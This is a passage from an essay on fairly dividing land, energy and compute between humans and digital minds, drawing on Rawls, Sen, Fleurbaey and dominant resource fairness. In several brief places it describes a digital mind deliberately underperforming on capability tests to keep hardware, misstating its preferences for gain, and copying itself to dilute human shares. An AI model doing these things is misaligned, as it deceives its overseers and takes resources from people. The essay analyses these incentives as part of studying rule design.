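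Kaplan supports sharing the data, but thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. He has good evidence for the first point. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests:

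| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference in their scores. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. If a digital mind's share of compute depended on its perplexity, the mind could improve as much as o3 did over GPT-4o without giving up any hardware.

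The measure would be easy to game. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely make a model's perplexity worse while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

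Even honest developers can get scores that aren't comparable, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct most of the difference.

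A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, two models might answer ten yes-or-no questions by picking whichever answer they rate more probable. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.10.

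The date when progress sped up also depends on how capability is measured. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year, seven times faster, from February 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024. It also reports that progress on METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. An indexed share would have started falling faster in 2024 or in 2026, depending on which measure the rule used.

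Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a better way to judge danger, but it would assign each digital mind three numbers instead of one share.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every one-unit step represents the same difference, as with degrees Celsius. If Lewis is right, a rule like "half as capable as the best model" has no clear meaning. A capability-indexed share can partly avoid this problem by using a pass-or-fail test, such as holding a conversation at human speed. Officials then need to know only how much hardware it takes to pass. But someone still has to choose the test, and a mind that cares about music may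 see little merit in a share based on conversation.

### Who measures, and who gains from errors

Inspectors can check a fixed quota by counting only hardware, but they have to agree on what an operation is. Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin does 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, compared with twice as many on older chips. A quota of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore allows 4.4 times as much Rubin hardware if the rule counts 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones.

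A proportional share requires a count of all the compute in the world and everyone entitled to a part of it. Anyone who hides a data centre lowers the counted total and so reduces everyone else's share. A share adjusted for efficiency requires knowing how much a mind can do with its hardware, which is the most private information of all.

| Rule | What someone has to measure | Errors that favour the holder | Errors that favour others |
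|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | the holder's hardware | missing some of it | counting some of it twice |
| Proportional share | all hardware and all claimants | missing claimants | missing data centres |
| Capability-indexed share | hardware needed to do the stated thing | underestimating efficiency | overestimating efficiency |

The people who build or run a system usually know the most about its efficiency. A digital mind, or the company that runs it, could deliberately do badly on a test to keep more hardware. Humans have much less room to exaggerate their needs, at least for food, because no one would believe a person who claimed to need 25,000 kilocalories a day.

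It is already difficult to measure AI companies from outside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and information about a digital mind's most efficient methods would help others in the same way, so an honest mind and a cheating one could both refuse to publish the evidence.

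Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance. California already divides the work between companies and public bodies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, has them disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends going further, with independent testing at every stage from training to use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the kind of access its own risk teams have. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. Inspectors with that much access could probably police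 a capability-indexed share, provided that neither humans nor digital minds alone appointed them.

They would still make mistakes, which could harm either the mind or everyone else. If they assume the 216-fold gain when a mind's software has improved only 4.8-fold, the mind is left with 1/45 of the hardware it needs. It could slow down instead of stopping, but one subjective year would take 45 calendar years. If they make the opposite mistake, the mind keeps 45 times the hardware it needs, leaving less for everyone else.

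A rule could limit the harm by letting an indexed share fall by no more than half each year, whatever the index shows. If efficiency actually rose sixfold each year, a mind would have an eighth of its original hardware after three years and could do 27 times as much with it, while others would have the remaining seven eighths. If efficiency rose only 4.8-fold over the three years, a mind left with an eighth of its hardware would run at 60 percent of its original speed.

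## Whether one index can rank bundles for minds with different needs

Farmland, joules and FLOP/s each leave out something that one kind of mind needs, so the natural next step is to combine several resources in one index. The philosopher John Rawls needed an index like this for *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows inequalities of wealth and power only if they benefit the worst-off group, so applying it requires identifying that group. Rawls compared people by their *primary goods*, which are useful for almost any plan of life, rather than by their happiness. *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (Rawls 1982) lists these goods as basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

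Rawls thought the weights would be fairly easy to find. Everyone has the same basic liberties, so these need no weight. Better-off people usually have more of everything else, so we can identify the worst-off group without weights, then ask which mix of goods a typical member would rationally prefer. This method fails for humans and digital minds. In the earlier market example, the human ended up with 90 units of land and 10 of compute, and the digital mind with 10 of land and 90 of compute. Neither has more of both, so we already need the weights to tell which is worse off.

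The economist Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that weighting several primary goods is "in principle as difficult" as comparing people's welfare, a comparison Rawls had hoped to avoid. Arrow's example is a person with haemophilia who needs $4,000 of treatment a year to be about as safe from bleeding as anyone else. On the same income as a healthy person, they are clearly worse off. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but then someone has to decide how much money makes up for a given loss of health, and people will disagree.

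In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) granted that an index of primary goods would work quite well if people were very similar. But people's needs vary with health, climate and even body size. A human and a digital mind differ much more than any two humans do.

### Common weights and personal weights

The tastes from the market example can be written as two utility functions of land L and compute C:

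H: L^0.9 × C^0.1

Digital mind: L^0.1 × C^0.9

Let bundle a be 4 units of land and 1 of compute, written (4, 1), and let bundle b be (1, 4). The human's utility is 3.48 with a and 1.15 with b. The digital mind's utility is 1.15 with a and 3.48 with b.

The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in *Primary Goods Reconsidered* (1990) that an index of primary goods imposes somebody's idea of a good life if its weights are the same for everyone. For example, using the human's function for both parties would rate the digital mind three times better off with a than with b, although the digital mind would choose b.

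A compromise such as √(L × C) also has a drawback. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, argues that if a theory measures people's situations by several kinds of means, departing from it can generally make everyone better off. Suppose the two parties split 5 units of land and 5 of compute equally, so the index is 2.5 for each. If they trade until the human has bundle a and the digital mind has bundle b, each party's utility rises from 2.5 to 3.48, but the index falls to 2 for both, so an authority that followed the index would forbid a trade that both parties want.

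The other option is to use each party's own weights. The human with bundle a and the digital mind with bundle b then both score 3.48. Because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, equal scores don't show that the two are equally well off. Showing that requires comparing their welfare, which brings back the problem of the super-beneficiary. Sen gives a human example, in which one person gets half as much utility as another from any given income. A rule that maximises total utility then gives that person less income as well.

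The economist Fleurbaey (2006) argues in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that Arneson's dilemma holds only if the index must ignore how a party ranks bundles other than its own. Suppose a human would prefer an equal split of everything to their own bundle, while a digital mind prefers its own bundle to the equal split. There is a good case that the human is treated worse, based on the two parties' rankings alone, without measuring anyone's welfare. Indices built on a reference bundle extend this idea to other cases.

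### Having more of everything

Weights seem unnecessary if one party has more of every resource. The rule that this party is better off is called *dominance*, and it sounds almost too obvious to question. But Fleurbaey proves in his Theorem 5 that dominance conflicts with respect for each party's own preferences. Two more bundles are enough to show it:

| Bundle | Land | Compute | Human's utility | Digital mind's utility |
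|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 3.48 | 1.15 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 3.48 |
| c | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.37 | 1.04 |
| d | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.25 | 3.59 |

Now compare four situations:

1. The human with d is better off than the digital mind with b, because d has more land and more compute.
2. The digital mind with b is better off than it would be with a, because it prefers b.
3. The digital mind with a is better off than the human with c, because a has more land and more compute.
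4. The human with c is better off than they would be with d, because they prefer c.

The chain implies that the human with d is better off than the human with d. No index can assign numbers to these situations, because the number for the human with d would have to be larger than itself. The argument doesn't rely on comparing the human's utility with the digital mind's.

The same construction works whenever two parties disagree about a pair of bundles. If we take slightly less of the bundle the first party prefers and slightly more of the other, with changes too small to alter the first party's choice, the four comparisons form a cycle. This happens even when the disagreement is tiny. If the exponents were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, there would still be a cycle, with margins of 0.01 instead of 0.1. An index can therefore apply dominance to all bundles and respect everyone's preferences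 only if all minds rank the bundles the same way.

Dominance is the better rule to give up. In the first comparison, the human has slightly more of both resources but very little of the one they care about. They would rather have (2, 1) than d, while the digital mind would find (2, 1) far worse than its own bundle. Tungodden and Vallentyne give a starker example in *Liberal Resourcism*. One person has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost entirely about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost entirely about oranges. The first person has more of both fruits, but it would be odd to call them better off.

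Tungodden and Vallentyne also show that a conflict arises even when both parties hold the same bundle. Suppose any given bundle makes everyone equally well off, but the human is better off with bundle a than with b, and the digital mind is better off with b than with a. The human with a is then better off than the human with b, who is as well off as the digital mind with b, who is better off than the digital mind with a. So the human with a is better off than the digital mind with a, which contradicts the assumption. An index based only on the bundle, whether measured in joules, hectares or a weighted mix, will therefore sometimes conflict with what a party wants for itself.

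The problem does not arise for budgets when everyone faces the same prices. Fleurbaey extends his theorem to sets of options, where dominance creates no cycle if, for any two sets, one offers at least as much as the other. Budgets at common prices meet this condition because the larger of any two can buy everything the smaller one can. The condition can fail when prices change. A budget from late 2023 might buy more wheat than one from late 2025 but fewer accelerator-hours, and then the cycle can return.

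### Transfers from richer to poorer

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that even a modest egalitarian rule about transfers, which needs no index, conflicts with the Pareto principle as soon as two parties' preferences differ. Under the transfer rule, if one party has more of everything than another, it is no worse for society if the richer party gives the poorer one some of its bundle, as long as the giver doesn't end up the poorer of the two. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one division to another, the preferred division is better.

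The same utility functions can illustrate the conflict. Each bundle below lists land first, and the utilities are in brackets:

| Division | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 20 (20.0) | 30, 30 (30.0) |
| Q | 22, 22 (22.0) | 28, 28 (28.0) |
| R | 21, 40 (22.4) | 13, 31 (28.4) |
| S | 18, 39 (19.4) | 16, 32 (29.9) |

In P, the digital mind has more of every resource than the human. If it gives the human 2 units of each, the result is Q, which is at least as good as P by the transfer rule. Both parties prefer R to Q, so R is better than Q. In R, the human has more of every resource, and giving the digital mind 3 units of land and 1 of compute leads to S, which is at least as good as R by the same rule. Together, these comparisons imply that S is better than P, but both parties prefer P to S, which implies that P is better than S.

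The totals change in this example. P and Q divide 50 units of land and 50 of compute, while R and S divide 34 of land and 71 of compute. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict disappears if exactly two parties share fixed totals. With three or more parties, no ranking can satisfy both rules for every combination of preferences, even if the totals are fixed. Negotiators who treated humanity and digital minds as two blocs, each with a single set of preferences, could therefore use the transfer rule safely until the totals changed, for example because someone built another chip factory.

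### Goods that only one party wants

These theorems assume that everyone benefits from more of every good. Rawls's approach needs a similar assumption. Arneson's *Rawls responsibility and distributive justice* describes primary goods as general-purpose resources that any rational person would want more of. Food doesn't fit that description for a digital mind.

The cycle remains even without the assumption. Suppose the first number in each of the bundles a to d stands for food instead of land, and the human cares only about food and the digital mind only about compute. The human still prefers c to d, the digital mind still prefers b to a, and the other two comparisons still follow from dominance.

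Different needs make the problem easier in one way, because dominance is much less tempting. A warehouse full of wheat doesn't make a digital mind better off unless it can sell the wheat. If humans and digital minds needed entirely different things, they would have nothing to fight over, because humans could have all the food and digital minds all the chips.

But fields and data centres compete for land and energy, so the conflict moves to those resources. Finding weights also becomes harder. A digital mind that can't sell food won't give up any compute for it, so its weight for food is zero. For a hungry human, food matters more than anything else. An index could cover only the goods that both parties want, but it would leave out food, which humans need most. On balance, the failure of the assumption makes the problem worse.

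The human's utility function also implies that a billion times as much compute makes up for losing nine tenths of one's land, which is absurd for someone who lives off that land. Ferretti (2022), in *Measuring freedom*, distinguishes which swaps between primary goods are acceptable from which are feasible. No swap for compute is acceptable if it leaves a person with too little food to survive. An index can allow for this by putting a minimum of food first, as Rawls puts basic liberties before income, and weighing only what is left. That seems sensible, but the cycle can still arise for land and compute above the minimum.

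### Rawls's reply

Rawls replied to Arrow that the index isn't meant to measure well-being. He called the choice of an index "a moral and practical problem". He thought people with opposing ideas of a good life will never agree on how to compare their happiness, but may agree on a public list of what citizens can claim from one another. He also knew about the conflict with unanimous preference, which Allan Gibbard had demonstrated in 1979 for a simple version of the difference principle, but didn't think it was serious because the Pareto principle is subordinate in his theory.

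This position is coherent, and it breaks the cycle by giving the common index priority over the second and fourth comparisons. Its drawback is the kind of blocked trade described above. Rawls could avoid most of that problem by using the index to set initial shares and letting people trade afterwards.

His reasons for using the same index for everyone are harder to extend to digital minds. He contrasts two formulas:

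w = u(x, y) and g = f(x, p)

Rawls contrasts two functions. In the first, well-being w depends on a person's goods and circumstances x and on their personal features y, such as desires and abilities. In the second, his own, the index g depends on primary goods x and on a list of features p that is the same for everyone, including a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A digital mind might have both of these features. But Rawls also assumes that everyone's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and he sets special medical needs aside. No normal range covers both a body that needs 2,500 kilocalories a day and a program that needs a petabyte of memory.

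Rawls also expects people to adjust their tastes to the share they are likely to get. In his view, someone miserable without expensive wine has no claim to a larger income than someone content with milk, bread and beans. Part of a digital mind's demand for compute resembles the taste for wine, since the mind can run more slowly and lose only calendar time, whereas nobody can adjust to having no food. But Rawls holds people responsible for their tastes because they help to form them, and a digital mind could reasonably reply that its developer chose its tastes.

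### How far partial agreement goes

Sen thinks a theory of justice can do without a complete index. His "intersection approach" considers every reasonable set of weights and accepts only the rankings that hold under all of them. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he wrote that it "can indeed take us quite a distance". Suppose the exponent on land can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the exponents on land and compute sum to 1. Then (4, 1), meaning 4 units of land and 1 of compute, ranks above (1, 1.1) under every set of weights, although it contains less compute. The ranking of (4, 1) and (1, 4) depends on the weights, so the approach leaves those two unranked.

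Tungodden and Vallentyne reply that the intersection approach goes too far. A bundle with more of everything ranks higher under every set of positive weights, so the approach includes dominance, and the cycle returns. They would compare two parties only if the parties have the same preferences, or preferences with the same structure but with the resources in different roles. The human and the digital mind in the example meet this condition, because swapping land and compute turns one utility function into the other. The human with (4, 1) would therefore be as well off as the digital mind with (1, 4).

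With these utility functions, however, the answer depends on the units. If we measure land in units half as large, the human's bundle becomes (8, 1), and its mirror image is (1, 8). In the original units, that is half a unit of land and 8 of compute, which the digital mind much prefers to (1, 4), so the two bundles can't both make it as well off as the human. Someone must still decide how much land corresponds to how much compute, which the index was supposed to determine. Real preferences are also unlikely to be mirror images, since only the digital mind can pause when supplies run out.

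Sen's approach does better if it ignores small differences. For any bundle, the human's utility divided by the digital mind's is (L/C)^0.8. If nobody has more than nine times as much of one resource as of the other, the two utilities differ by a factor of at most 9^0.8, or about 5.8. If dominance then applies only when one party has at least six times as much of both resources, an index that compares the two utilities directly will always agree with dominance and with each party's own preferences, so no cycle can arise.

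This weaker rule could identify extreme inequality, such as a digital mind with six times as much land and compute as a human. But it could not rank the more typical case of a human with 90 units of land and 10 of compute against a digital mind with 10 units of land and 90 of compute. No margin would be large enough for food and compute, because a digital mind may have any amount of compute and no food.

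## Dividing several resources at once with reference bundles and dominant shares

Two working rules divide several resources without using market prices or ranking bundles by their contents alone. Economists developed one for people with different tastes, and computer scientists developed the other for programs that share a data centre.

Pazner and Schmeidler showed in 1974 that an efficient division without envy may not exist. In *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978), they proposed a different test of equality. It measures what each party has by the multiple of a fixed reference bundle that the party considers exactly as good. Two parties are equally well off if their multiples are the same.

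The human has 4 units of land and 1 of compute, written (4, 1), and the digital mind has (1, 4). By the utility functions in the last section, each gets a utility of 3.48 from its own bundle. If the reference bundle is (1, 1), both would be just as happy with 3.48 units of each resource, so they are equally well off.

If the reference is now (4, 1), the human's multiple is 1, because the human holds that bundle. The digital mind gets only 1.15 from (4, 1) and would need 3.03 times as much to match what it gets from its own bundle.

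| Reference bundle | Human's multiple | Digital mind's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| (4, 1) | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| (1, 4) | 3.03 | 1.00 |

To fill in this table, each party only has to say which of two bundles it prefers. Nobody has to compare the two parties' happiness, and squaring the digital mind's utility function would not change any of the numbers.

The method also avoids the cycle in the last section. A human with (1.1, 4.1) has more of both resources than a digital mind with (1, 4), but with reference (1, 1) the human's multiple is only 1.25. Having more of everything guarantees a higher multiple only when both bundles have the same proportions as the reference. Fleurbaey proves that if an index keeps this much of the dominance rule, respects each party's preferences and is continuous, it must depend only on preference rankings, so it cannot use measured happiness.

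### Choosing the reference bundle

The reference bundle now determines who comes out ahead. With these utility functions, if the reference contains L₀ units of land and C₀ of compute,

digital mind's multiple / human's multiple = (L₀/C₀)^0.8

for the two bundles above. A reference with a lot of land makes the digital mind look rich, because it would take a huge amount of such a bundle to satisfy it. An authority that wanted to help the worse-off party would then give more to the human. In the extreme case of a reference that contains only food, no multiple would satisfy a digital mind, so it would count as infinitely well off whatever it had.

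A critic might object that nobody holds the reference bundle, so it has no bearing on who is better off. Fleurbaey's comparison with an equal split, from the last section, answers this if everyone has a right to an equal share of the total resources. He also thinks principles of fairness should determine how we compare people's situations, which is how he interprets Rawls's remark that the index is a moral problem. On this view, choosing a reference bundle is a moral decision that should be made openly. That seems right, because negotiators can argue about stated amounts of land and compute. Using a unit like the joule also favours somebody, but less visibly.

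The obvious candidate for the reference bundle is the total supply. *Two Criteria for Social Decisions* (Fleurbaey 2004) defines the value of a bundle as the percentage of total consumption its owner would accept in exchange for it. In the earlier market example, with 100 units each of land and compute, the human had 90 units of land and 10 of compute, and would accept about 72 percent of the total supply of each instead. The digital mind had 10 units of land and 90 of compute, and would accept the same percentage, so in this example the rule agrees with a market that starts from equal budgets.

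Using the total also makes the choice of units irrelevant, since measuring land in half-hectares changes nobody's percentage. But the reference then changes whenever the total does. Suppose the world's compute grows from 100 to 400 units while land stays at 100. The table shows the efficient divisions that give both parties the same multiple:

| Reference | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (1, 1) | 99 land, 220 compute | 1 land, 180 compute |
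| The total supply, (100, 400) | 90 land, 40 compute | 10 land, 360 compute |

If the reference bundle is the total, the digital mind gets 270 of the 300 new units of compute. Under the old reference, it gets only 90 of them and gives up most of its land. The human has more of both resources, so the digital mind would prefer the human's share, even though under the rule they are equally well off. Most of the benefit from new chip factories would therefore go to humans if a treaty fixed the reference bundle once, and to digital minds if the treaty updated it.

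Fleurbaey compares the Pazner-Schmeidler criterion with a market criterion based on equal budgets. The market criterion is a little more sensitive to efficiency, while the Pazner-Schmeidler criterion gives more weight to equal shares. He rejects the market criterion when preferences aren't *convex*, that is, when a party may like two bundles equally but like a mixture of them less. Digital minds could easily have such preferences. For example, one design might store a brain's connections in memory and another might recompute them at every step, and hardware halfway between what each needs might suit neither.

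### Equal dominant shares

Data-centre users also need different mixtures of resources for their programs, and a scheduler has to divide the machines among them every few seconds. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for this. Each user takes some fraction of the total supply of each resource. The largest of these fractions is the user's *dominant share*, and the corresponding resource is its *dominant resource*. The rule gives every user the same dominant share and makes that share as large as possible.

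Their example has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is dominant. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are dominant. If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, the rule requires

2y/9 = z/3

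y + 3z ≤ 9 (processors)

4y + z ≤ 18 (memory)

The first line gives y = 1.5z. Processors run out first, when 4.5z = 9, so z = 2 and y = 3. User 1 gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Each user gets two thirds of the total supply of its dominant resource, and 4 gigabytes of memory are left over.

An index with fixed weights can leave a user worse off than an equal split of the machines would. In their conference slides, Ghodsi and colleagues add up each user's shares of all resources and make the sums equal. In their example, two users share 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. The first needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes per task, while the second needs 1 processor for every 2 gigabytes. The first user gets 43 percent of both resources, less than the half it would get by taking its share of the machines and working separately.

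Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule is envy-free and efficient, like a market with equal budgets. They also proved that everyone does at least as well as they would with an equal split of every resource, and that nobody can gain by lying about what they need, a property called *strategyproofness*.

In a market with equal budgets and few traders, a user can gain by lying about what it needs. In the 9-processor example, user 2 would get about 55 percent of the processors if it told the truth, and 60 percent if it falsely claimed to need 2 gigabytes per task. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie would get user 2 extra memory it couldn't use, but no more processors.

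### Energy and land

Suppose humans and digital minds share 100 hectares of farmland and 1,000 kilowatts, with one negotiator for each side. A human needs half a hectare and 2.3 kilowatts, the world average. A digital mind needs 1.3 kilowatts and, say, 10 square metres for its part of a data centre. Each human takes 0.5 percent of the land and 0.23 percent of the energy, so land is the humans' dominant resource. Energy is dominant for the digital minds, at 0.13 percent each. Equal dominant shares give this division:

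| | Land | Energy | Number supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 68.5 percent | 31.5 percent | 137 |
| Digital minds | 0.5 percent | 68.5 percent | 527 |
| Unused | 31 percent | none | |

The sides have equal shares, but one supports almost four times as many minds as the other. Only the proportions of a party's needs affect its share. If digital minds needed twice as much of everything, their side would still get 68.5 percent but could run only half as many minds. The division therefore gives no extra resources to the super-beneficiary for being efficient or to a human for needing more. *eFAIR* (2026), a paper on running AI models with limited electricity, points out that equal resource shares can produce unequal progress, and that the choice of what to measure determines who counts as underserved.

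The result also depends on how much land the parties count. If the total were 200 hectares instead of 100, the same half hectare would be a smaller share, and the division would support 208 humans and 401 digital minds. The extra land would reduce the number of digital minds by a quarter, even though there was already more land than anyone used. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can prevent such losses if it is also efficient and guarantees everyone a share. Human negotiators would therefore have a reason to push for counting poor land, as long as someone could farm it.

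### Fixed proportions and later versions

The four proofs assume that everyone uses resources in fixed proportions. For example, if each of someone's tasks needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte, then with 5 processors and 1.8 gigabytes they can run 1.8 tasks and get nothing from the extra 1.4 processors. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that, under this assumption, the rule is the same as Pazner and Schmeidler's. A dominant share of two thirds is exactly as good for its holder as two thirds of everything, so the total supply is the reference bundle.

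Parkes and colleagues also extend the rule to users who don't need every resource. Suppose one human needs land and a trace of energy, while two digital minds need energy and a trace of land. Each digital mind gets about half of the energy, and the human gets about half of the land. The rest of the land goes unused because no energy is left. But if the human needs no energy and the digital minds need no land, the human gets all the land. So a tiny change in needs can double the human's share.

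Food is harder to fit in, because half the food a person needs may not keep them alive. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks come only in whole units, no rule can be strategyproof and efficient while guaranteeing everyone at least the value of an equal split. They propose a rule that gives up strategyproofness and limits envy to one unit. That gap is tolerable for computing jobs, but not when one unit is a year of someone's food.

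Equal dominant shares can also be wasteful. If we measure a user's benefit by the share of its dominant resource it can use, the total benefit with m resources can be as low as about 1/m of the maximum. Parkes and colleagues show that the same holds for any rule that is strategyproof, or envy-free, or at least as good for everyone as an equal split. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) compares a rule with a less demanding standard, the best division that is both envy-free and at least as good for everyone as an equal split.

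Two recent papers do not assume that resources are used in fixed proportions. *FairSynergy* (Oguzhan B., 2025) describes a system for fleets of drones, cars or phones in which compute can substitute for human labelling of data, using the same kind of utility function as the land-and-compute example. The system gives each additional unit to whichever machine would gain the most accuracy. This raised the fleet's accuracy by up to 25 percent in use and 11 percent in training. The rule works because accuracy is a common unit for measuring every machine's gains. If humans and digital minds had such a unit, the same rule would give nearly everything to the super-beneficiary for as long as its gains stayed larger.

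Braik, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems*, model the dependencies between each user's resources more realistically and equalise shares only of scarce resources. In one of their examples, two users want (6, 9) and (8, 1) from a supply of 10 units of each resource. Only the first resource is scarce, but the original rule gives the first user 4 units of it, because that user's dominant resource is the plentiful one. Their version gives both users 5 units. In tests on records from Amazon's cloud and a model of a mobile network, it improved satisfaction by up to 80 percent over methods that ignored these dependencies.

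### When one side multiplies

Under both rules, the division depends on the number of claimants. Suppose the 100 hectares and 1,000 kilowatts go to 100 humans and 100 digital minds, each with a separate claim to an equal dominant share. Each human gets 0.68 hectares and 3.2 kilowatts, and each digital mind gets 6.8 kilowatts. If the digital minds then copy themselves until there are 900, each human gets 0.11 hectares and 0.49 kilowatts, and each digital mind gets 1.06 kilowatts. The digital minds' combined share of the energy rises from 68 to 95 percent.

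After the copying, 89 hectares lie idle although each human has only about a fifth of the land they need. The rule assumes that people can't use land without a matching amount of energy, but people farmed for thousands of years without tractors. The version from Braik and colleagues would correct this. Energy is scarce and land isn't, so everyone would get one kilowatt and each human could have the full half hectare. One kilowatt is slightly more than the average supply per person in India. But digital minds would still hold 90 percent of the energy, and another round of copying would cut everyone's share again.

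Pazner and Schmeidler's rule is even more sensitive to copying. When one human and one digital mind divide 100 units of land and 100 of compute, with the total as the reference bundle, the human gets 90 units of land. With nine digital minds, the human gets 17. A market with equal budgets would leave the human 50, because nine digital minds would bid up the price of compute and make land relatively cheap. In the market, the human benefits from wanting what few others want, and the reference-bundle rule removes that advantage. Fleurbaey requires only that rankings stay the same when the numbers of all parties and the amounts of all resources are multiplied by the same factor, which doesn't cover copying only one side.

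A rule could give each side a fixed weight and let its members divide that side's share. Parkes and colleagues prove that the four properties still hold when users have different weights, if the definitions take the weights into account. But their weights reflect what each user contributed to the pool, which would favour whoever already owns the land and chips. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead base shares on which agent started which. AI agents in their system can start other agents to help them, and the standard of fairness gives each original agent an equal share to split with its helpers. If three original agents share 12 processing units, each gets 4. If one of them starts seven helpers, those eight agents get half a unit each, and the other two original agents still get 4 each.

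This is sensible for helpers that exist to finish someone else's task. But a copy with interests of its own could reasonably complain that its share depends on how many other copies there are, as a child might if the state gave every family the same food ration regardless of size.

### Finding out what each party wants

Pazner and Schmeidler's rule requires people to compare their own bundle with bundles they have never held, and they can gain by lying about the comparison. In the earlier example, one human and one digital mind divide 100 units each of land and compute, with the total as the reference bundle. If the digital mind pretends to care equally about land and compute, it gets about 37 units of land and 84 of compute. Its true utility rises from 72 to 77, while the human's falls from 72 to 55. A developer could get much of the same land without lying by building a digital mind that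 really wants it.

Dominant resource fairness needs much less information, since an operator can measure which resources a program uses. It is also strategyproof, so users gain nothing by misstating what they need, as long as each program uses resources in fixed proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues report that people have gamed such measurements under other rules. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80 percent of the time, so users ran pointless loops to keep the machines busy.

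Lee and colleagues measure slowdown instead of resources, because memory, processing and bandwidth have different units but a shortage of any of them makes an agent slower. Slowdown is the time an agent takes on shared machines, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. They estimate the time it would take alone from earlier tests of the hardware, with average errors below 2 percent. Slowdown could be a good common measure for digital minds, which lose only calendar time when they wait. It doesn't work for people, because they die if they wait too long for food.

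## Refusing a common measure for Earth's biosphere

Every measure so far sets an exchange rate between land and compute, openly or not. Many people would refuse any such rate for the Amazon rainforest, or for the biosphere as a whole, meaning all of Earth's living things and their habitats. Offering more compute wouldn't change their minds, because they object to setting a rate at all.

People who refuse a common measure for the biosphere have different reasons. Some think nobody can rank a forest against a data centre. Others think people can rank the two by judgement, but not by converting both into one unit. Still others object to pricing a forest at all, even if someone could work out the right number. It matters which view is right, because not all of them give a reason to keep the forest.

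### The small-improvement argument

Imagine that a government can use a valley to keep an old forest or to build a data centre for 100,000 digital minds. Its advisers study both options for a year and can't call either one better. They might conclude that the two are equally good, but an argument associated with the philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that this is wrong:

1. The forest is neither better nor worse than the data centre.
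2. The data centre with one extra accelerator is better than the data centre without it.
3. The data centre with the extra accelerator is still not better than the forest.

If the forest and the original data centre were exactly equal, any improvement to the data centre, even one more chip, would make it better than the forest. That seems absurd, so the forest is neither better nor worse than the data centre, nor equal to it. Many philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. Raz's own example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) discuss in *Incommensurable Values* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

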